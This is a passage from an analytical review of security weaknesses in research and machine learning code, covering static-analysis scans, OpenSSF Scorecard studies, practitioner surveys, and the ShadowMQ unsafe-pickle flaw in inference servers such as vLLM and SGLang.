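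The same could happen with a security fix. If a company replaces an unsafe pickle loader only in its own fork, it protects itself, but anyone who downloads the original still gets the unsafe loader. Bhatia and colleagues did not count security fixes separately, and their data come from before the boom in commercial language models, when fewer companies had a reason to send fixes back.

### From code quality to security

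Code smells are different from vulnerabilities. None of the 32 patterns that Agh and colleagues counted concerns whether a program's input comes from a trusted source, and most of the ten that Giordano and colleagues counted measure length or complexity. Loading a pickle file, which can run malicious code, takes one short, clear line. The research tool that passes any address it receives to the operating system would be no safer if every function were documented and the tool were tested on a hundred valid addresses. An untidy script that reads only its author's own files, by contrast, may put nobody at risk.

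Published reviews disagree on whether smells predict even ordinary defects. Smells could plausibly lead to defects, because a programmer who misunderstands a tangled function is more likely to break it when changing it. But long programs also contain more smells and more bugs because they have more code. In the large projects that Giordano and colleagues studied, each of the ten smells correlated more strongly with the number of lines than with the number of contributors, changes or stars. A researcher who didn't allow for length could therefore find that smells predict bugs even if smells do no harm. The answer may also depend on the smell, since an unused import is usually harmless while an undefined variable can stop the program. If the connection with ordinary bugs is this uncertain, smell counts are a weak basis for any claim about security.

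The engineering practices in the conference repositories affect security more directly, mainly after someone discovers a flaw. If a project has a dependency file, its users can check in seconds whether the file lists a package named in a security advisory. Packaging helps because a fix to a shared library reaches everyone who updates it. Wolter and Veeramacheneni point out that when people copy code into their own projects instead, each copy needs a separate fix. Tests make it safer to replace a dangerous component because they show the maintainer what the replacement has broken.

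By this reasoning, poor engineering should do more to delay fixes than to create flaws. But good engineering doesn't guarantee a quick fix. Wolter and Veeramacheneni describe the large frameworks that researchers build on as carefully tested. PyTorch is one of the most popular of these, but its developers took about two years to make their safer loader the default. They could use tests to find out which programs the change would break, but they still had to decide whether to accept the breakage.

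## Security scans of research code

Code smells are a poor guide to security, so several groups have searched research code directly for security weaknesses. They mostly used static analysis and other automatic tools, whose counts of weaknesses need careful interpretation.

### Credentials and pickles on Kaggle

In 2023, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group of security specialists, used two free tools to analyse about 3.5 million Python files and notebooks that people had run on Kaggle between April 2020 and August 2023. TruffleHog searches for passwords and access keys and tests whether they still work. Semgrep is a static analysis tool, which the team ran with 162 rules.

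TruffleHog found more than 140 working credentials for services such as OpenAI, GitHub and Amazon's cloud, which anyone who read the code could have used. Unlike an unsafe loader, this mistake mostly hurts the person who makes it. People therefore already have a reason to avoid it, so exposed keys probably result more from ignorance or inattention than from a lack of rewards. But the credentials were rare, at about one for every 25,000 of the 3.5 million files. The rate per notebook was higher because many files were successive versions of the same notebook, but the team had no ordinary code to compare it with.

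The team also counted almost 5,000 direct imports of pickle and only nine of ONNX, a safer format for storing models. In more than 45,000 other places, the code loaded a pickle file through pandas, joblib or NumPy, three libraries for handling data. The comparison with ONNX is a little unfair, because notebooks also use pickle to save tables and lists, which ONNX doesn't store.

The team found no notebook that loaded a model or saved object from a source an attacker could easily hijack, and no links to sites that Google lists as malicious. Kaggle limits the damage a hostile file can do by running notebooks in temporary environments, away from the user's own computer.

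NVIDIA's explanation is that researchers put rapid experiments first and don't think of themselves as targets, because they rarely run production services. This is plausible, but it combines pressure for speed with a mistaken belief about risk, and nobody can tell from code alone which mattered more. Kaggle is an extreme case, since its competitions reward quick iteration and accuracy, so the team analyzed more than 300 highly ranked machine learning repositories on GitHub in a similar way. They found exposed credentials and the full range of other problems there too, so the habits aren't peculiar to Kaggle. But they published no counts, and the problems may have been much rarer than on Kaggle.

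### Why raw totals mislead

Bhuiyan, Prowell and colleagues, in *Shifting Left for Machine Learning*, scanned a smaller and more select group of projects. They chose 278 repositories that use supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answers. Each had at least ten contributors and five changes a month, so none was a forgotten student project. The researchers ran Bandit, a static analysis tool for Python, and then read the flagged code to remove false alarms. They were left with 3,964 weaknesses of 22 types in 36,022 scripts. About 8% of the scripts had at least one. (The paper's own figures, 9% to 16% depending on the website, are higher, apparently because they are averages across repositories.)

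The 3,964 findings are less alarming on closer inspection. A third of them, 1,328, are uses of a "potentially dangerous function", such as the one that loads a pickle file. Bhuiyan and colleagues counted every use without checking whether it was dangerous in that program. In one of their examples, the flagged line only imports Python's module for running other programs. Another 509 are random numbers too predictable for cryptography, but the example in the paper uses them to pick colours. The researchers also counted each hard-coded password under two CWE numbers, which adds 110 to the total. Their example of a password is a placeholder that language software uses for unknown words.

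These three groups make up just over half of the total. Some findings are probably serious, and the paper shows what looks like a real secret key in a music classification project. But the total doesn't show how many findings are like that key rather than like the colours.

Static analysis produces many false positives, warnings that turn out not to matter, because the danger often depends on facts that aren't in the code. The line `pickle.load(f)` looks the same whether `f` is a file the author saved a minute ago or one a stranger uploaded. A good tool can trace where `f` came from within the program, but it can't determine who will supply the file or whether anyone will run that part of the program.

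The problem isn't specific to machine learning. In *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026) reviewed 246 security analysers from the academic literature and found that attackers could rarely exploit the weaknesses these tools detect. The tools' creators had mostly tested them on small collections of code they had put together themselves, so the published accuracy figures aren't very reliable.

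Accuracy also depends on what counts as a correct warning. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* cites an earlier measurement of Bandit's precision, in which 90.79% of its warnings were correct. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the more negative review. If Bandit warns that a line loads a pickle, and it does, one reviewer will call the warning correct, while a stricter reviewer will first check whether an attacker could supply the file.

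One remedy is to keep only the warnings about code that runs in a situation of interest. The remote code execution study did this by tracing which functions a program calls while it loads a model. This may discard some real problems, because which function a Python program calls is sometimes determined only as it runs. Static analysis also misses any flaw that matches none of its rules, so a raw count of warnings can be too low as well as too high.

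### Security habits in research software

Another approach is to check whether a project has habits that ought to prevent or limit attacks. Scorecard, a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), does this automatically. It runs up to 18 checks on a repository's files, settings and recent history. They cover, for example, whether a second person reviews each change, whether the project is still active, and whether its releases carry a digital signature that would reveal tampering. Each check gives a score from 0 to 10, and the overall result is a weighted average:

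overall score = Σ(w × s) / Σw

Here s is the score on a check and w is its weight. *OpenSSF Scorecard* (Zahan, Kanakiya and colleagues, 2022) gives a weight of 10 to a practice whose absence poses a critical risk, 7.5 for a high risk, 5 for a medium one and 2.5 for a low one. The average leaves out any check the tool can't run. One check looks up known vulnerabilities, but none searches the program's own code for new ones.

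Hegewald and Beyer (2025) applied Scorecard to 3,248 repositories from all academic disciplines in *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software*. Most came from the *Journal of Open Source Software*, whose reviewers inspect the code and expect at least three months of work behind it, so these projects should be better than typical research code. Their mean score was 3.5 out of 10, below the minimum of 7 that OpenSSF recommends. About 63% scored zero for reviewing changes, and 70% scored zero for protecting their main branch, the official copy of the code, against unreviewed or destructive changes. About 63% had no known unfixed vulnerabilities in their own code or the packages they depend on, but 22% had at least ten.

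For comparison, Hegewald and Beyer calculated average Scorecard scores of 4.82 for packages on npm and 4.79 for those on PyPI, its Python equivalent, from data that Zahan and colleagues had collected in May 2022. They warned that the older data came from an earlier version of Scorecard and might not be directly comparable.

| Check | Research software, 2025 | npm, 2022 | PyPI, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
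| Project is active | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Someone reviews changes | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Main branch has protection | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Project has a licence | 9.7 | 6.9 | 8.8 |
| No known vulnerabilities | 7.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Automated jobs have limited permissions | 0.3 | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| Dependencies have fixed versions | 0.1 | 9.5 | 8.7 |

Research software scored about as well as ordinary packages, or better, on activity, code review, branch protection and licences. It scored worse on vulnerabilities, permissions and dependencies, but Scorecard's developers changed how they scored all three between the two studies. The older version gave a project with no automated jobs 10 out of 10 for permissions, because it had found no job with excessive permissions. The newer version leaves out the check for such projects. It also counts known vulnerabilities in a project's dependencies, which the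 older version ignored.

These changes are large enough to explain the whole gap. Applying Scorecard's weights to the average npm scores gives an overall score of about 4.9. Replacing the npm scores for vulnerabilities, permissions and dependencies with the research software's scores lowers it to about 3.3, slightly below the research average. The calculation is rough, and part of the difference on these checks may be real. But the comparison gives no good reason to think that research software has worse security habits than the average public package.

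In *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security*, Kalu, Thiruvathukal and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by running Scorecard themselves on both groups they compared. The median score was 2.9 for 5,937 research repositories and 3.9 for 2,575 repositories of the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many established open-source projects. The researchers included Apache, a demanding standard, only for context.

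Within the research software, scores seem to depend a good deal on who maintains it. Projects run by a community or foundation had a median of 3.6, close to Apache's, while those run by individuals had 2.7. Software maintained by companies scored 3.0, slightly below the 3.1 for research groups, so commercial ownership alone brought no visible advantage. However, companies may review their code privately, which Scorecard would not detect.

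It is also uncertain how much a higher score protects anyone. In *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, Zahan and Williams (2025) studied almost 147,000 npm packages and found fewer known vulnerabilities in those with higher scores. This may be partly because the overall score includes a check for known vulnerabilities. When they compared similar packages, those with higher scores took longer on average to replace vulnerable dependencies, although the opposite was true of larger, newer and more popular projects.

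Hegewald and Beyer noticed that research projects skip even easy security measures, and took this as a sign that their developers don't know about them. But they called the causes speculative and asked for surveys of developers. A lack of reward would produce the same pattern, since researchers gain no citations by protecting a branch, even if they know how.

### A scan of code from security conferences

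Looking at code by security researchers can help separate the effect of knowledge from that of reward. Rani and Christian Rossow studied code from security conferences. They started with 2,268 papers and were able to download material for 1,892 of them. Many of the downloads contained only web pages, data or documents, leaving 1,388 releases with code.

The scans used Semgrep to find suspicious lines of code, and Trivy to look for leaked credentials and compare the packages each project lists with a database of known vulnerabilities. Semgrep produced 75,851 candidate findings and Trivy's package check produced 56,580, for a total of 132,431. The package findings are weak evidence of how careful the researchers were, because a package's flaws may have been discovered only after the researchers recorded its version.

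The most common type of weakness was unsafe deserialization, which includes loading an untrusted pickle. The tools flagged it in 611 releases, or 44%. They flagged risky use of operating system commands in 400. Both counts appear to combine the two tools' results, so they may include releases that merely list an old package with a known flaw of that type.

### How many of the warnings mattered

Rani and Rossow then reviewed 250 findings in context. To choose them, they sorted all the candidates into 4,194 types, one for each Semgrep rule or known package vulnerability. Of these, 287 occurred in at least 30 releases, and they kept the 50 most widespread. For each of the 50 types, they picked five releases and took one finding from each release.

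This method is good for comparing how the same warning turns out in different projects. But it gives every common type equal weight and leaves out the rare ones, so the 250 findings aren't a random sample of the 132,431. Multiplying the share of relevant findings by the total would not reliably estimate the number of real problems.

| Label | Meaning | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | The condition behind the warning is absent | 138 (55.2%) |
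| Hardening recommendation | The code is unsafe, but the reviewers found no route for an attacker in its current use | 102 (40.8%) |
| Contextual risk | An attacker has a plausible route if someone reuses the code in a realistic way | 10 (4.0%) |

The 44.8% figure for security-relevant findings is the sum of the hardening recommendations and the contextual risks. Only one finding in 25 came with a plausible attack.

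In one false positive, Semgrep flagged a program for downloading files from addresses that could vary. The reviewers found that the addresses all came from a fixed list in the program, so no outsider could change them.

Two programs that both use pickle show the difference between a hardening recommendation and a contextual risk. Each caches the result of a slow calculation in a pickle file so that it needn't repeat the work. One is a verifier, which reads a file describing a property to check and puts the cache beside that file. It also stores a checksum, a short code calculated from the description, to detect when the cache is out of date. On the next run, it loads the pickle before comparing the checksum, so any hostile code in the pickle runs before the check. Research groups often share such descriptions as benchmarks, so an attacker could publish an ordinary-looking benchmark with a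 malicious cache beside it. Anyone who ran the verifier on that benchmark would run the attacker's code.

The other program uses the same functions, but it chooses the cache file's name itself and never reads a cache from outside in normal use, so Rani and Rossow labelled it a hardening recommendation. The label is borderline, because they also say that a warning about unreachable code may be a false positive. A stricter reviewer might have classified many of the 102 as false positives, which would have sharply reduced the 44.8%. The classification of the ten contextual risks is firmer, because each has a specific route for an attacker.

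The ten also include the research tool that puts a machine's address into an operating system command. This is dangerous because the shell, the program that interprets such commands, treats certain punctuation marks as the start of a new command. Text that begins as an address can therefore continue as an instruction to delete files. A programmer can usually prevent this by passing the address separately, without involving the shell. The safer version takes about as long to write, so a deadline alone is a poor explanation for the unsafe one.

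Reviewing findings by hand is slow, but language models may be able to do it affordably. Rani and Rossow gave the same 250 findings to models that could search the repositories. Claude Sonnet 5 matched the researchers' judgement of whether a finding was relevant in 94.4% of cases, at about $0.23 per finding. At that price, reviewing all 132,431 findings would cost around $30,000. However, the model identified only four of the ten contextual risks. GPT-5.6 identified nine, but about 40% of the findings it classified as contextual risks belonged in other categories.

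### Do specialists write safer code?

Code released with security conference papers contains many of these insecure patterns, including unsafe pickle loading. People who publish on security are more likely than most to have heard of that danger, which suggests that ignorance is not the only cause. Some of them probably knew the safer method and still used the convenient one. The explanation based on rewards predicts this choice, since artifact evaluation gives no credit for security.

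But the choice may have been sensible, because the reviewers found no route for an attacker in the large majority of cases. Rani and Rossow therefore decline to treat unsafe code as evidence of negligence. Someone who later puts the code behind a public service may also be better placed than the original author to notice the danger.

The authors may also know less about secure coding than the name of the conference suggests. Security research includes cryptography, hardware and attacks on AI models, and a specialist in one of these may know little about writing safe Python. Some of the flagged files come from other people's software that the authors copied into their repositories. Researchers who demonstrate an attack may also include vulnerable code on purpose.

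Rani and Rossow did not scan code from ordinary machine learning papers for comparison, which is a larger gap in the evidence. If such a scan flagged unsafe deserialization in 80% of releases, the 44% at security conferences would suggest that expertise helps a great deal but doesn't solve the problem. If it flagged 45%, expertise would seem to make hardly any difference. The comparison would also have to account for programming language, because pickle is a Python module and security researchers write a lot of code in other languages.

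The earlier scans can't fill this gap, because a difference between any two of the studies could easily come from their methods. NVIDIA also used Semgrep, but it chose its own rules and reported the number of imports and loads instead of the share of projects affected. Bhuiyan and colleagues used a different tool and reported the share of scripts affected.

The verifier checks whether its cache is out of date, but its developers apparently did not consider that a stranger might have supplied it. Knowing that pickle is dangerous doesn't help much if a developer doesn't notice that a file could come from an attacker, and training may do little to prevent this kind of oversight. A safer format, such as SafeTensors or JSON, protects people even when they aren't thinking about attackers.

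## Surveys and interviews with machine learning practitioners

Several research teams have questioned people who build machine learning systems for a living, because unsafe code doesn't show whether its author didn't know about the danger, thought it was someone else's problem or ran out of time. Most of their questions concerned adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on the models themselves. These attacks include poisoning, which plants bad examples in the training data, and evasion, which alters an input, such as a photograph, so that the model gets it wrong. The teams asked much less about ordinary software flaws, such as unsafe pickle loading.

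### A small survey from 2026

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals to test five hypotheses. They recruited participants at a conference for women in cybersecurity in March 2023 and through an online platform for their university's graduates, so some of the answers may be much older than the paper. Ten of the 12 had worked in machine learning and nine in security, so they probably knew more about security than most machine learning practitioners.

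| Hypothesis | Reported result |
|---|---|
| A background in security, privacy or machine learning affects concern about attacks on models | Supported for security and partly for privacy |
| Professionals learn about these attacks from hacking competitions | Not supported, as nobody mentioned competitions |
| Companies follow good security practice | Not supported, and five of the 12 had met a vulnerability in a machine learning project |
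| Non-technical factors such as time, ethics and money affect whether people adopt security | Consistent, with ethics first and money last |
| Technical factors such as accuracy, time and performance affect it too | Consistent, with accuracy first |

About two thirds of the participants thought that security measures would mainly affect a model's accuracy. Another 16% chose the time the model takes, and 16% chose its overall performance. Some defences against attacks on models do make them less accurate, but this is a poor reason to leave most ordinary flaws unfixed. SafeTensors stores the same numbers as a pickle file, so switching to it doesn't change the model's answers.

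The low rating for money is hard to interpret. People may not like to tell a researcher that money matters more to them than ethics, and many employees don't control a budget. The survey is even less informative about deadlines. One hypothesis lists time as a non-technical factor, but the matching question offered only ethics, money, performance and convenience. Where participants could choose time, it meant the model's time rather than the staff's.

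Kakkad and colleagues also concluded that people with a background in security are more concerned about attacks on models. The figures in their appendix don't support this. One of the seven participants who had studied security rated it "extremely relevant" to machine learning, compared with three of the five who hadn't.

The calculation is wrong too. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as unlikely as the observed one. There are 792 ways to choose which seven of the 12 people had studied security, and 28 of them give the observed result. This is the 0.035 that the paper reports, just below the usual limit of 0.05. But the test should also include the 29 ways that give even less likely results:

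p = (28 + 29) / 792 ≈ 0.07

Correcting the same mistake and some arithmetic errors raises the figure for security work experience from 0.017 to about 0.80, and the figure for privacy education from 0.001 to about 0.73. With only 12 people, the survey was unlikely to detect any but a very large difference.

For a second study, the team recruited 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University to try two hacking exercises. Twelve solved the first, but nobody solved the second, which involved poisoning a chatbot's training data. Nine had learned about attacks on websites from such exercises before, and one had learned about attacks on models. The team had asked for security enthusiasts, and only two of the 15 specialised in AI, so the results are weak evidence of what ordinary machine learning students know.

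### Not knowing about a threat

Most of the evidence that practitioners do not know about these attacks is older. *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) reports an online survey run between July and October 2020. Ninety-four people completed the questionnaire, and removing the students left 83. Some later papers, including the one by Kakkad and colleagues, wrongly give the sample as 72.

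Of these 83, 24% had never heard of any of four attacks on models, although 65% considered it important or very important to secure their models. People who had worked with machine learning for longer knew somewhat more about security, but those who considered security more important or had higher degrees did not.

The paper's title quotes a participant who had never thought about security, mainly because their systems were "research oriented rather than production oriented". NVIDIA's security team suggested a similar reason for the unsafe code it found on Kaggle.

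Ignorance may be more common than these figures suggest. Only 6% of the 1,471 people who opened the survey finished it. The introduction stated that the survey was about security and privacy, so people who already cared about these topics were probably more likely to continue.

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, 22 of them in security-sensitive fields such as banking and healthcare. All 28 said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only five had a working knowledge of attacks on models. One security analyst worried more about fraudulent emails and malware, and thought attacks on models looked "futuristic".

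*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners. Of these, 82% considered themselves knowledgeable about machine learning, 34.5% about security and 28.7% about attacks on models. Those who knew about attacks on models reported more protective measures at their organisations. Their knowledge may have led to the protection, but companies that take security seriously probably also teach their staff about it, which would explain the same pattern.

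Some practitioners know about an attack but decide it doesn't threaten them. When Grosse and colleagues described poisoning, participants who dismissed it most often said that outsiders couldn't reach their training data. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European start-ups, and about half doubted that real attackers had the motive or the ability. Some of the people who dismiss these attacks are probably right, and security training wouldn't necessarily change their decisions.

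### Leaving security to someone else

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, asked 21 practitioners why they didn't defend their models against attacks. Nearly half didn't know about the attacks, and only one had put a defence in place. Even those who learned of the attacks during the interview often thought defending against them was someone else's job. An engineer with 14 years of experience said "It's not my problem, actually" and said the security programmer was responsible. Others named the web developers, the IT department or the owner of the company.

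Boenisch and colleagues found companies of all sizes in which nobody was responsible for the security of their machine learning models. Many of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed had little contact with their company's security team, and one manager at a bank described the two groups as living in different worlds.

Four of the 15 people whom Bieringer and colleagues interviewed placed responsibility for security elsewhere, such as with a client or another team. Many security analysts told Kumar and colleagues that they expected the algorithms in frameworks such as PyTorch to be already secure against attacks on models. The researchers suggest that the analysts were used to ordinary software and assumed that large companies had tested their libraries. PyTorch's security policy, however, leaves it to users to keep strangers off the network when they train across several machines.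 If users and framework developers each rely on the other for protection, the system is left unprotected.

Lack of responsibility is closer to lack of reward than to ignorance, because employees rarely get credit for doing work that isn't theirs. One of Mink and colleagues' participants had taken security and privacy courses only because they helped to convince large clients. Though a single case, it shows that customers' demands can lead people to learn about security. Another participant removed private information from a dataset without being told to, because it seemed right.

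### Too little time or money

The engineer who said that security wasn't their problem also told Mink and colleagues that projects were "squeezed into very short time intervals", with no time or energy left for defences. This engineer would need both responsibility for security and longer deadlines to work on it.

Lack of time can also cause ignorance, as it did for another participant, who had no time to read the research papers that explain the attacks. A third, who worked on military projects, estimated that a proper defence would need three or four specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. These obstacles apply more to attacks on models, where defences are still a research problem, than to ordinary flaws with known fixes.

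Mink and colleagues recruited through Upwork, a website for freelancers, whose users may have shorter projects than permanent employees. They also aimed to find which obstacles exist and deliberately didn't measure how common each one is. Their interviews therefore show that time pressure stops some people from working on security, but not how much it matters compared with the other reasons.

The other studies cover time even less well.

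| Study | Sample | Not knowing | Not being responsible | Lacking time or money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 28 organisations | Five had working knowledge | Some relied on suppliers | Six would assign staff, but no question about deadlines |
| Boenisch and colleagues | 83 people | 24% knew none of four attacks | Asked who was in charge | Not measured |
| Grosse and colleagues | 139 people | 28.7% reported knowledge of attacks | Not measured | Not measured |
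| Bieringer and colleagues | 15 people | Few attacks were well known | Four placed it elsewhere | Not measured |
| Mink and colleagues | 21 people | Nearly half didn't know | Several, no count | Several, no count |
| Kakkad and colleagues | 12 people | Background only | Not measured | Rated money, not staff time |

Ignorance of attacks is the best documented of the three obstacles, partly because researchers asked about it most often. It is also the easiest to measure, since researchers can list some attacks in a questionnaire and count how many people recognise them. Someone who has never heard of an attack can't say whether they would have had the time or the authority to prevent it, so a lack of either may go unreported.

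Two studies give indirect evidence about priorities. When Bieringer and colleagues asked 14 start-up employees which goals were on their company's checklist for machine learning, 13 named performance and six named security. All the organisations Kumar and colleagues interviewed called security important, but only six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to deal with attacks on models. These answers predate the boom in commercial language models, and companies may well employ more specialists now.

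### Attacks on models and ordinary flaws

All this evidence mostly concerns attacks on models, which is its main weakness. Whether someone knows about evasion doesn't show whether they would avoid loading a stranger's pickle file. Mink and colleagues explicitly left out attacks that also affect ordinary software, and none of the six teams reports asking whether participants knew that opening a model file can run a program.

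Practitioners seem to know more about ordinary security than about attacks on models. Grosse and colleagues asked participants an open question about the most pressing security challenges before describing any attacks. They classified 35 of the challenges named as ordinary security problems, such as access control and flaws in open-source packages, and 21 as attacks on models. Thirteen of the 15 people in Bieringer and colleagues' interviews mentioned an ordinary defence, such as passwords or encryption, while eight mentioned something that would protect a model. In Boenisch and colleagues' survey, the defences that participants had used most included access control and general system security. The low figures for awareness of attacks on models therefore probably understate what practitioners know about ordinary flaws.

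When asked about planting a backdoor in a model, one start-up employee replied that this could happen only through Python modules that were "somewhat wicked". Bieringer and colleagues had meant a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into the model, so they treat the answer as a confusion between two subjects. But a malicious Python package is also a real danger.

When Kumar and colleagues asked 28 organisations to choose the attack that would affect them most, none chose the exploitation of software dependencies or an attack on the machine learning supply chain, although 16 of them built their models with frameworks such as PyTorch, which bring in many dependencies. Each organisation could name only one attack, so many may have considered these two nearly as serious as the one they chose.

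### Training, and a comparison with ordinary developers

Few practitioners learn about security during their education. Only 30% of Boenisch and colleagues' participants had learned about the security and privacy of machine learning at university, while most had picked it up through practice or private study. At the European start-ups, 12 of 14 people had attended lectures or seminars on machine learning, and six had a similar background in security. The security training that Mink and colleagues' participants received from their employers mostly covered passwords, phishing and access to data.

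University courses may not help much in their present form. Three of the 21 people in those interviews had covered attacks on models at university, and although each could name a threat, none could describe a specific defence. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) still describes practitioners' awareness as low and gives the lack of university training as a significant reason. However, Appel reviewed earlier research rather than questioning practitioners, and the main figures come from the 2020 survey, so courses may have improved since then.

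Ordinary programmers may be no better prepared. In *Unintentional Security Flaws in Code* (2024), 94% of the computer science students, who ranged from undergraduates to doctoral students, had received no training in code security. There seem to have been only about 17 students, however, and the researchers wanted people with limited knowledge. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites a 2014 survey of 417 researchers at British universities. Of these, 56% developed their own software, and a fifth of them had no training in software development.

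*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of software developers who use AI coding assistants, also reports gaps in security knowledge, uncertainty about who is accountable for AI-written code, and a tendency to put functionality or deadlines before security. Mink and colleagues mention an earlier survey in which fewer than a quarter of app developers had access to security experts. Machine learning practitioners may be unusual only in that they also face attacks most programmers never meet. Settling this would require asking both groups the same questions about ordinary flaws.

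Boenisch and colleagues describe two experiments on how ordinary programmers handle security. Acar and colleagues gave programming tasks to Python developers and found that professionals' code was no more secure than students' code. Each year of experience raised the likelihood of a secure solution by about 5%, but security was poor in both groups. Naiakshina and colleagues gave a task to 20 computer science students, who put functionality first. Knowing about security didn't guarantee that a student would write secure code, and security researchers' own releases also contain unsafe loading. The students used significantly more security measures only when the instructions explicitly asked for them.

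## Case histories: flaws that travelled from one project to another

Experiments with students test how one person handles one short task, so they don't show what happens as other developers extend the code, copy parts of it and sometimes repair it. The inference servers vLLM and SGLang, which many companies depend on, have developed this way. Security researchers have found the same kind of flaw in both and in at least four similar programs.

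### From two papers to common servers

vLLM began at the University of California, Berkeley, as a way to waste less memory. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the server stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that it needn't calculate them again. This store, the KV cache, takes up a lot of space. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, calculated that one mid-sized model needs 800 kilobytes per token, or about 1.6 gigabytes for a request of 2,048 tokens. Existing servers reserved the maximum space for each request in advance. In the researchers' tests, only 20.4% to 38.2% of the cache memory in those servers held useful data.

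PagedAttention divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens and allocates them as the answer grows. In one test, the graphics processor (GPU) had room for about 15,700 tokens. If a server reserves 2,048 for every request, it can work on seven requests at once. If the average request needs only 500, allocating blocks on demand lets it work on about 30. The server then produces more answers per hour on the same expensive hardware.

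Kwon and colleagues reported that vLLM had two to four times the throughput of the best existing systems, with similar delays for users. One of those systems, Orca, wasn't publicly available, so they wrote their own version for the comparison. They released vLLM's code with the paper. The engine had about 8,500 lines of Python and 2,000 lines of lower-level code.

*SGLang* (2023), by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and elsewhere, describes a server for programs that call a model many times. These calls often begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions, so SGLang keeps the cache after a request finishes and reuses it for later requests with the same opening. The paper reports up to 6.4 times the throughput of competing systems, including vLLM, although chats with long answers gained almost nothing. Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, was already using SGLang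 to run some of its models.

vLLM and SGLang were closely connected from the start. Lianmin Zheng worked on both, and by the time the SGLang paper was finished, vLLM's developers had added part of SGLang's caching method as an experimental feature. The SGLang researchers therefore compared their system with an older version of vLLM, 0.2.5.

Both projects grew quickly. According to vLLM's own review of 2024, its contributors increased from 190 to 740 that year and its monthly downloads from 6,000 to 27,000. It was running Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, and some of LinkedIn's AI features. According to Bornstein, Cui and Raghuram (2026), in *Investing in Inferact*, vLLM had more than 2,000 contributors by January 2026 and was running on over 400,000 GPUs at any given moment. They were announcing their investment in the maintainers' new company, so they had a reason to stress vLLM's popularity.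 A later version, *Release v0.28.0*, combined 584 changes from 270 people, 76 of them new to the project.

SGLang has become vLLM's main open-source rival. *vLLM vs. SGLang* (Clyburn, 2026), a guide from the software company Red Hat, compares the two for production use. Google, NVIDIA, Meta and Amazon's cloud business were among the sponsors of LMSYS's *SGLang Summit 2026*, a conference held that November.

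### A message that can run code

Some models are too big for one GPU or even one machine, so the parts of an inference server must send each other instructions. In the original vLLM design, a central scheduler sends every GPU worker a message at each step that lists the tokens to process and the location of their memory blocks. Several projects pickle such messages and send them with ZeroMQ, a free messaging library. Its Python version, pyzmq, has a function, `recv_pyobj`, that receives and unpickles a message in one call.

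Unpickling a message can run code, so it is safe only if the program can trust everyone able to send it one. In the typical case of the flaw, the program accepted messages over a network, didn't check who had sent them, and unpickled whatever arrived. Developers could protect it by limiting connections to the same machine, checking the sender, or using a format that holds only data.

Oligo Security, a company that sells software for detecting attacks, named this pattern ShadowMQ in November 2025, after finding it in six projects. It also reported thousands of ZeroMQ sockets (points where a program accepts network connections) that anyone on the internet could reach. This figure is hard to interpret because Oligo recognised the sockets by the first bytes that ZeroMQ sends when a connection opens, and any program that uses the library sends the same bytes. Oligo says some of the sockets clearly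 belonged to working inference servers but doesn't estimate how many. It demonstrated attacks on two of the six projects and reported no real attack through the flaw.

### How the six projects responded

The table gives Oligo's dates and the state of each project in November 2025.

| Project | Origin | Date | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | Meta | October 2024 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
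| vLLM | University research | May 2025 | Left the old engine unfixed, but a newer default engine was safe |
| TensorRT-LLM | NVIDIA | May 2025 | Added a check on the sender |
| Max Server | Modular | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with msgpack |
| SGLang | University research | Not given | Made incomplete fixes |
| Sarathi-Serve | Microsoft | Not given | None |

Oligo first noticed the problem in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models. BeyondMachines, a security news site, reports that Meta removed the danger by switching to JSON, a format that stores data without instructions to run, and Pydantic, a library that checks whether incoming data has the expected form. Modular, an AI infrastructure company, made a similar change, using msgpack, a compact format that also stores data without instructions to run.

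NVIDIA chose to check the sender using HMAC, which calculates a short code for each message from a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. This blocks senders who don't have the key, but it doesn't make pickle safer, so an attacker who steals the key from one machine could still attack the others. Adding HMAC may have been a smaller change than replacing pickle, since the developers could keep sending the same objects.

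It is hard to say how serious these flaws were. The Hacker News, a security news site, reports two severity scores for Meta's flaw, 6.3 ("medium" on the usual scale) and 9.3 ("critical"). A vulnerable socket is a minor problem if only trusted machines can reach it, but an emergency if it is open to the internet.

Sarathi-Serve is an experimental server from Microsoft's researchers. Oligo described it as still vulnerable in November 2025, and no fix seems to have been announced since. Leaving the flaw unfixed may be reasonable if only researchers run the server, on private machines. But the code is public, and anyone who builds a service on it will have to find and fix the flaw themselves.

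### What happened to vLLM's old engine

vLLM's maintainers "decided not to fix this issue" in the vulnerable engine, V0, according to the project's own advisory, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026) reproduces. They explained that the repair would be "fairly invasive" and that V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0. They advised anyone still using V0 across several machines to keep those machines on a secure network. Oligo, however, credits vLLM with fixing the flaw by replacing V0 with a safe engine, V1.

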